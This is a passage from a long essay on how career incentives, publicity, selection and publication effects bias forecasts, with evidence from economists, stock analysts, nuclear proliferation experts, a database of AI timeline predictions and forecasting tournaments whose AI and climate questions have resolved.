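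The difference between employers has held up better. Mitchell and Pearce found that independents were bolder than economists at financial institutions. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2007) found a pattern consistent with the publicity explanation in 26 years of growth forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce also cite a study by Pons-Novell that found differences between employers in the Livingston survey, which does not name its respondents. The publicity explanation does not easily explain that result, because an unsigned forecast earns no publicity. Economists may have given the survey the same numbers they were already giving to clients, or independents may actually see the economy differently.

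### Stock analysts and the price of boldness

Stock analysts at brokerage houses forecast the profits of companies whose shares their employers may be selling. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious house. Among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to make such a move.

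Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when the analyst's employer had underwritten a company's shares, or helped bring them to market. This makes it harder to argue that optimistic analysts did better simply because they had more appealing personalities, since optimism was rewarded most where the employer had most to gain from it. Hong and Kubik also found that optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, during the stock-market mania shortly before their study. The reward for optimism pushed forecasts in one direction, unlike the publicity motive among economists.

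Bold forecasts seem riskier early in a career. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts therefore have good reason to stay close to the consensus.

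A bold forecast may reflect better information rather than a bid for attention. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience and had been more accurate in the past. Better-informed forecasters should depart from the consensus more often, so distance from it is a poor measure of distortion on its own.

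### When the outcome is decades away

The sizes of these effects do not apply to long-range forecasts, because nobody can convert 0.22 percentage points of economic growth into years on a timeline. The same motives also affect long-range forecasters, but they work differently when nobody will know the outcome for decades.

In a contest over next year's growth, a forecaster who exaggerates has to be right occasionally to collect the reward. In a contest over a date 25 years away, the prize counts today for only about 2% of its value, on the assumptions used earlier for *w*. A forecaster might still exaggerate because an extreme date attracts attention immediately. Laster and colleagues call a version of this the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index in which journalists kept their contacts. An economist who always predicts a crash gets a call whenever a journalist needs that prediction,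 whether or not a crash ever comes. This seems to describe publicity for distant dates better than a contest does.

In Laster and colleagues' model, if too many forecasters make high predictions, low ones become more rewarding, because fewer people would share the publicity if a low prediction came true. That keeps the average close to the truth when high and low outcomes are equally likely. This correction depends on eventually finding out who was right. If newspapers prefer early dates to late ones regardless of accuracy, nothing in the model pulls the average back toward the truth, so the average is less trustworthy.

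The desire to look well informed also affects long-range forecasts differently. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, the audience eventually compares the forecast with what happened. An audience that cannot wait until 2050 has to judge the forecaster another way, most easily by comparing the forecast with what it already believes. This makes staying near the consensus safer than it was in the worked example. Vague statements are safer still, which may be one reason so many people say "decades away" or "sooner than you think" without giving a date.

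### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022

Few studies have compared experts' long-range probabilities with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for such probabilities in 1988 and 1997 as a small addition to a larger project on political forecasting, and by 2022 the 25-year forecasts could all be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

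Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each list had 21 entries, including Pakistan, Iran, Japan and Sweden, and one entry for terrorist groups and other non-state actors. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession, and estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat.

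The researchers promised anonymity to ease concerns about professional embarrassment. They asked for quick best guesses on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1988 experts had said that the subject occupied a good part of their careers. The 1997 experts had rated their own expertise highly, which the researchers had asked participants to do only if they had written on the subject. Nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, not members of the general public.

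The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The base-rate rule gave every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
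| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy declined over longer horizons, but proliferation experts still did well at 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within that time and 9% to countries that did not. Non-experts had given 52% and 13%. Experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts at any horizon.

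Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether careers distort experts' forecasts. They expected experts on nuclear proliferation to exaggerate the danger, because these experts matter more if many countries are about to build bombs. At the 25-year horizon, the experts overestimated the danger by about 4 percentage points on average, but non-experts overestimated it by about 6. Across all horizons, experts overestimated it by 1 point and non-experts by 3.

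The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, while the non-experts were wrong 37 times out of 83. Both groups underestimated the risk that borders would change, the experts slightly more. Experts inflating the importance of their field would have overestimated it.

The proliferation experts also gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, while the non-experts gave it 13%. The experts were more accurate because no nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. But that is only one outcome to judge them by, and they would have scored worse than the non-experts if a war had occurred.

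The study supports only tentative conclusions. Only 15 people across the two rounds counted as proliferation experts, and the uncertainty ranges for the experts' and non-experts' overestimates overlap. All the changes in nuclear status came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The coarse scale made people round small probabilities, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also picked slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

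Anonymity removed most of the reward for exaggerating, since nobody could build a reputation on an extreme forecast they hadn't signed. The results are therefore some evidence that working in a field had not inflated experts' private estimates of its risks. They don't show whether the same experts sounded more alarmed in grant applications or on television.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years mostly raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. In a technology forecast, the same mistake would make arrival look later than the forecaster's own short-range beliefs imply. This could be mistaken for caution, but it would not require any career pressure.

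### Ridicule and attention among AI researchers

AI researchers have had reasons to predict both earlier and later dates than they believed. After the AI winters, a researcher who predicted human-level AI within a few years could expect colleagues to think less of them. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. A young researcher who privately expected rapid progress could have gathered from this remark that others might not take the prediction seriously.

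Predicting an early date for AGI could also make a researcher's name, because such predictions attract journalists, conference organisers and people who already believe that AGI is close. As AI improved, predictions that had sounded eccentric in one decade became reasonable for a senior scientist to make in the next.

The direction of herding therefore depends on a researcher's colleagues. Suppose a researcher's honest forecast is 2040. She might say 2050 in a university department where most people expect 2070, to avoid seeming naive, and 2035 in a company where most people expect 2030, to avoid seeming out of touch. Both answers are closer to the local consensus than her honest forecast, and they are 15 years apart. If she wanted attention instead, she could shift her forecast the other way in each place, since 2030 would stand out in the department and 2060 would stand out in the company.

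Seniority probably matters too. If AI laboratories and universities treat newcomers the way brokerage houses did, junior researchers will stay closer to the consensus than established ones. Geoffrey Hinton was eminent enough to withstand ridicule better than almost anyone in the field. He left Google in 2023, partly so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and said then that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. But he attributed the change to AI's progress, and because his evidence and his employment changed at about the same time, we can't tell how much each affected his forecast.

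AI experts predicted that recent advances would come later than they did, and the reason is just as unclear. Fear of looking foolish could explain this, but superforecasters and the general public predicted even later dates, and most of them had no reputation among AI researchers to lose.

The proliferation study gives a modest reason to doubt that AI researchers distort their forecasts in an anonymous survey merely to make their field seem important. The comparison is loose because proliferation experts study bombs that other people build, while many AI researchers are building the technology they forecast and may be influenced by hopes for their own work.

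A survey could measure the pressure directly by asking researchers when they expect a technology to arrive and randomly assigning them to answer either anonymously or under their own names. If the signed forecasts were later than the anonymous ones in universities but earlier in companies, that would show the pressure pushing in opposite directions, and an average across the whole field could hide both effects because they would offset each other.

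## What a database of AI predictions shows about lifetimes, careers and selection

People have long suspected AI forecasters of choosing dates that suit them. Some suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Others suspect that they name a date about twenty years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that they will have retired before anyone can check. Researchers can test both ideas with a list of predictions that includes the predictors' ages and occupations, and can also see whether people who work on AI give different dates from people who do not.

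The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to compile such a list. They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Many did not predict a date, and some were philosophical arguments that AI was impossible. Of these, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. They classed 62 as predictions by experts and 33 as predictions by journalists, writers and other amateurs.

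Very few predictors had given a year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Armstrong turned each statement into a single date. When someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superhuman one, he used that date unchanged, because the list contained about equal numbers of each. He had to guess whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Armstrong and Sotala published the data and encouraged readers to produce their own estimates.

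AI Impacts, a research group that studies when AI will match people, took up the invitation and cut the 95 timelines to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and it added a few that were missing. It also used a slightly different method to date each prediction, recording the first year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not. By this method, "in 100 years" and "within 100 years" give the same date, while Armstrong's method could place them 50 years apart. The median prediction is 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by AI Impacts', a small difference compared with the 50-year gaps that Armstrong and Sotala often found between experts.

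### The predictor's own lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote in his book *Flesh and Machines* that the two years matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

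Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), an essay on his blog The Technium. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope in predictions about other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall on or before that date. He gathered predictions of the singularity, a moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. Half of them placed the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

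Half falls short of most, and the generous lifespan favors the law. Suppose a man born in 1967 predicts AI for 2045. If he lives to 70, the age Maes used, he will miss it by eight years. If he lives to 80, he will see it two years before he dies, as the law describes. If he lives to 100, he will see it 22 years before he dies, too early to count as a last-minute rescue.

Kelly's law is also looser than what Maes reported. She thought the predicted dates clustered at the end of the predictor's life, whereas Kelly required only that they fall within it. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years satisfies Kelly's law whether or not the thought of death influenced the forecast.

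Sotala checked the looser version by assuming that everyone would live to 80 and counting the predicted dates that came before the predictor's death. He found 31 out of 65. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 fell within the predictor's lifetime. The count was slightly biased against the law because Sotala included people of unknown age if they would obviously be dead by their predicted date, but had to leave out those who gave nearer dates. Even so, an informal check suggested that shuffling the ages at random would leave roughly the same share of dates within a lifetime.

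To test the stricter version, Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. In Armstrong's earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the count was 6 of 37. Armstrong and Sotala did not calculate how many dates would fall in that range by chance, but most would have if the law were strong.

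The 37 dates ranged from 41 years before the predictor's expected death to 184 years after it. They contain a slight hint of the pattern Maes saw. Nine fell in the year of the expected death or the ten years before it, compared with three in the decade before that and five in the ten years after. This bump would have disappeared if a few of the predictions had been different. Armstrong thought it possible that 50-year-olds were more likely to predict AI just within their lifetime, but called the effect very weak.

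Age provides another test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. In AI Impacts' version of the data it was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits. A few predictions of very remote dates can obscure a correlation, and AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* allows that some other effect may be masking the law, but it concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

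Maes may nevertheless have been right about her colleagues. They were predicting a technology that would save them from death, and AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not do that by itself. The database is therefore only modest evidence against wishful thinking in general. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would detect wishful thinking unrelated to the predictor's age.

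Kelly also had an explanation for his law that did not depend on a hope of rescue. He argued that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place future events in the part of the future they can picture. If so, young people should again predict longer waits than old people, but the young people in the database did not.

### Always about twenty years away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the career argument in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a date two decades away is near enough to attract attention, yet leaves time for a series of breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine today. Shorter dates are easier to dispute because a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world in less than 15 probably exists as a laboratory prototype. He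 added that twenty years may be about as long as a typical forecaster's career has left, which limits the damage from a bold prediction that fails. *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces the passage.

Only that last remark is about careers. An honest forecaster who sees no prototype has good reason to avoid predicting dates less than 15 years away, and anyone who wants readers has a reason to avoid predicting dates a century away.

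Forecasters also have little reason to predict dates much more than twenty years away. On the assumptions used earlier, the accountability weight *w* falls to about 10% after 15 years and 5% after 20, so another decade would hardly reduce their accountability further.

Predictions clustered around AI being 16 to 25 years away. This range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%), which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. But it also included 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and the two groups' predictions had a very similar spread overall.

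Non-experts' predictions clustered similarly, which weakens the career explanation. A journalist who writes one article about AI does not risk a career on the date, so if career risk produced the cluster, it should have been more pronounced among experts, but it was slightly less so. The comparison is not decisive, because non-experts may have repeated dates they heard from experts, and because writers need attention at least as much as scientists do. With so few predictions, chance could also easily produce a gap of ten percentage points between the groups, which could hide a modest career effect among the experts.

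The predictors' ages also count against the simple argument that forecasters choose the earliest date that falls after they retire. With retirement at 65, a 30-year-old would have to predict AI at least 35 years ahead, but a 60-year-old only five. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be strongly negative, but it is close to zero. Forecasters may instead feel that twenty years is safe without working out when they will retire, but in that case career length doesn't explain why they choose twenty years.

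Some of the cluster may come from how Armstrong read the statements. If he treated "within forty years" as a range starting on the day of the prediction, its midpoint would be 20 years away, even if the speaker meant that AI would probably take nearly forty. Experts and amateurs may also have used the same calculation. A common method was to extrapolate the growth in computing power to the point where a computer would match the brain, and a journalist could borrow that result from a scientist. Shared calculations could explain why both groups gave similar dates, but this method would produce a fixed calendar year, so the predicted wait should have shortened as that year approached.

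The predicted wait for AI changed little over time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI, so later predictors expected, if anything, a slightly longer wait. When AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000, the shares expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, most of the predictions came from the last decade or two of the collection, so they provide little evidence about longer trends.

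The six predictions from before 1980 look unusually optimistic. All gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance once in 64 times. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in 1973, their median answer was 50 years. That figure is rough, because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, but it suggests that the six optimists were not typical of their colleagues.

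A date that keeps receding can seem evasive, but an honest forecaster could also produce one. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year and sees no reason to revise that figure when a year passes without it. The chance that AI arrives within 20 years is then

1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50

so the median is 20 years away. If AI has not arrived ten years later, the same calculation still gives 20 years. AI Impacts makes the general point that reasonable beliefs can keep the date at a constant distance, and it considers the evidence for a self-serving choice of distance weak. The forecaster in this example does have a different fault, which is to learn nothing from a decade of research. That may have been excusable when progress was hard to measure, but it would be hard to defend in the 2020s.

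### Predictions that had already failed

By 2012, the predicted dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most of these predictions were made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala found that the number of years between each failed prediction and its predicted date followed much the same distribution as in the whole collection, again with many around twenty years. They inferred that recent predictions probably had the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

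AI Impacts showed that the inference does not work, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that 30 people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, with ten predicting AI in 10 years, ten in 20 and ten in 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, the count is as follows.

| Predicted wait | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 | 30 |
| 20 years | 40 | 20 |
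| 30 years | 40 | 10 |

Half of the failed predictions are for 10 years, compared with a third of all predictions, even though the forecasters' habits never changed. So when failed predictions have the same spread as the whole collection, recent forecasters probably made fewer long predictions than earlier ones. The resemblance that troubled Armstrong and Sotala would then be mildly good news for recent predictions.

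Directly comparing predictions made before and after 2000 suggests the opposite, because the two groups were similar. If the older forecasters used poor methods, that similarity is some reason to distrust the newer forecasters too. But 15 failures are too few to be conclusive, and a prediction that AI will arrive in 2030 had not failed by 2012 and still has not.

### Who makes predictions and which ones people record

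Predictions in the database differ most clearly by occupation. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* divides the predictions since 2000 into four groups, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

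The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the earliest predictions in each group and at least 60 among the latest. Katja Grace of AI Impacts adds in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015) that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. The bottom two rows are much less reliable because each is based on only six people. The colleague who did most of the sorting probably already knew some of the predictions, and Grace suspects that he was more likely to call people futurists if they sounded confident about futuristic technology.

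Selection could produce these differences, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a large group of people make honest guesses about when AI will arrive. The guesses average 2050, and they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If the third with the earliest dates enter the field, the average date inside it is

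*µ* − *ρ* × *k* × *σ*

Here *µ* is the average of all the guesses and *σ* is their standard deviation. *k* depends on the share of people who enter, and is 1.09 when a third do. *ρ* measures how closely people's choice of career follows their expectations about AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

When *ρ* is 1, everyone who expects AI before about 2041 enters the field and nobody else does. The average prediction inside the field is then 2050 − 1.09 × 20, or about 2028, while the two-thirds who stay outside average about 2061. A journalist who interviewed only people in the field would report a date 22 years earlier than the overall average.

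Real people also choose careers for the salary or because they enjoy programming. If *ρ* is only 0.5, the average is about 2039 inside the field and 2055 outside it. That 16-year gap is close to the 18 years between the medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers, so even fairly loose selection could account for most of the difference.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups' predictions as an upper limit on selection bias. The limit is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more decades for AI researchers compared with everyone else. AI Impacts expects most of the bias to be in the smaller, selected group, as in the example, where insiders' predictions are 22 years earlier than the overall average and outsiders' are only 11 years later. The bias affects the collected predictions because insiders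 make most of them. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions in the table, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at one group or the other.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect AI soon are more worried or excited about it, so they write more, and publishers probably prefer what they write. People also tend to publish opinions they think others do not share, which favours both unusually early and unusually late dates.

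The people who compile predictions can also introduce bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers included only those who chose 70 years, so the recorded date depended mainly on the wording of the question.

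Even a careful collector of predictions would miss some late ones. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect AI in ten different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. If each author expects AI in the middle of a decade, the collector will find five predictions that average 2025, although the ten authors' beliefs average 2050.

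Armstrong noticed another reason why doubters were missing from the early part of the database. In the first decades of computing, sceptics often declared AI impossible, which gave him no date to enter. Later sceptics were more likely to say that it would take a century or two. The early predictions therefore make opinion at that time look more uniformly hopeful than it was.

To estimate these publication effects, AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. People can answer a survey anonymously in a few minutes without having anything exciting to say, although they still choose whether to reply. In interviews by Alexander Kruel, which fall between a survey and a public statement, AI researchers' median was 2062, 11 years later than the median in comparable public statements. AGI researchers' median was 2031, two years earlier than in comparable statements. Another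 survey, of people outside the field, gave a date 23 years later than comparable statements, and three others fell within the expected range. From these rough comparisons, AI Impacts put the publication bias at less than a decade, well below its upper limit for the bias from optimists choosing to enter the field.

### Which group was nearer

The groups' medians differ enough that AI's recent progress is relevant to which is more accurate. If human-level AI arrives before 2042, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 will be closer than the other AI researchers' median of 2051. The median of the six "others" will be closer than 2051 only if human-level AI arrives after 2076.

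By late 2026 the early dates looked much more plausible than they had when people made them. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" by 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Roughly, this meant that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Mainstream researchers had also predicted at least one large step too late. As Todd notes, in December 2024 their median date for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

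AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two statements from September 2026 about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Both men's companies profit from excitement about AI, and neither man said what test the model had passed. AGI Society points out that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

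The later dates could still prove right for AI that meets a demanding definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May, of when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both again 16 to 25 years away. If the panel is right, the AI researchers' 2051 will have been the better forecast, at least for AI of that standard. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and the trend since then has favoured the people who expected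 AI soon.

It is much harder to tell why AGI researchers predicted earlier dates, if they did. Grace considered three explanations. The researchers may have known more because they were closer to the work. They may have been overoptimistic about their own projects, which is the planning fallacy. Or optimists may have been more likely to enter the field.

Grace tried to separate these explanations by the shape of the predictions. The planning fallacy might lead AGI researchers to cut every wait by the same proportion, such as half. Selection would make their predictions look like the earliest part of the other AI researchers' predictions. Expertise might narrow the range of predictions or rule out dates that less informed people still considered possible. She found that all three would give similar curves, each of which roughly fitted the data.

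Following the same people over time would help distinguish selection from expertise. If students expected AI to arrive early before they chose to work on AGI, that would point to selection. If their predicted dates moved earlier as they learned the subject, expertise would be a better explanation, although new colleagues and employers might also have influenced them.

An early arrival of AI would not by itself distinguish between the explanations. In the worked example, the people who enter the field expect AI in 2028 on average because expecting it early drew them in. If AI arrived in 2028, they would look well informed, even though they started with no more knowledge than the people who stayed out.

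## What forecasts that have come due show about the direction of error

The cultured-meat companies predicted their technology too early, but recent forecasts by AI researchers have mostly been too late. Readers therefore cannot correct the forecasts of people who work on a technology by always moving their dates later. Some questions that both insiders and outsiders answered have now resolved, which allows a fairer comparison of the two groups.

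### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

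Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results.

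| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures are most naturally read as the chance each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% on that measure. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%, so both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

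Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, predicting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

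The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI, but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. If a reader who distrusted the experts had moved each of their forecasts halfway towards the superforecasters', the hydrogen forecast would have improved from $3.50 to $4.00, and the carbon-capture forecast from 0.60 to 0.46 million tonnes. But the AI forecasts, which were already poor, would have become worse, with the average probability for the AI results falling from 24.6% to about 17%.

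We can't tell from the tournament whether the experts were more optimistic because they knew more or because of selection. Superforecasters may also rely too heavily on the fact that most things change slowly. The organisers paid for accuracy and had no research grants to give, so a wish for funding is a less likely explanation for the experts' optimism than it would be for optimism in a company's announcement.

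Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

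### A group that expected AI soon

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. It found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, so people interested in AI's dangers were probably overrepresented. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. If expecting such machines soon makes people overestimate the next year's progress, this group should have overestimated progress in 2025.

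Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the performance of human experts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
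| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The group was too optimistic about only one of the five benchmarks. Its largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores to escape scrutiny, and lowered their forecasts too much to account for that incentive.

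The nearly exact FrontierMath forecast combined errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result. Among similar people who answered a few weeks later, after the announcement, the median was about 10% above the result.

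Forecasts of AI's wider effects were less accurate. Respondents underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that this does not explain the whole miss, since even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

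Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained the result, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. Respondents were overconfident about revenue, where they had much less past data to go on.

### Milestones predicted in 2016 and 2022

AI researchers have a longer record on milestones outside benchmarks. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, which ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, partly by his own judgement. He counted six median dates that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers' prediction that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023 was exactly right.

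The even split depends partly on when he counted. Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a predicted date of 2026, so none of them could be late yet in 2023. Six of the fifteen had already happened, and they were the only milestones that arrived ahead of schedule. The other nine could still arrive late, which would add to the number of predicted dates that were too early.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than this panel expected and none later. This count is biased the other way. The panel's earliest date was 2024, so none of its dates could have been proved too early by 2023.

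The individual answers are better evidence that the second panel was too pessimistic. Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which the panel expected in 2027 but an AI had managed by 2019. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

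The typical predicted date moved only three years later in the six years between the two surveys. Alexander suggests that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard or a medium-hard task, whatever year it is. Giving such a number may also let them show support for the field without seeming naive, which would be a mild form of the reputational pressure described earlier. The habit did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 many medium-hard tasks were months away, and it produced dates that were years too late.

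The error was much larger for mathematics. One milestone, in Alexander's wording, was proving new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. The 2016 panel's median date for this was 2066 and the 2022 panel's was 2037, but AI was proving theorems of at least that difficulty in 2026.

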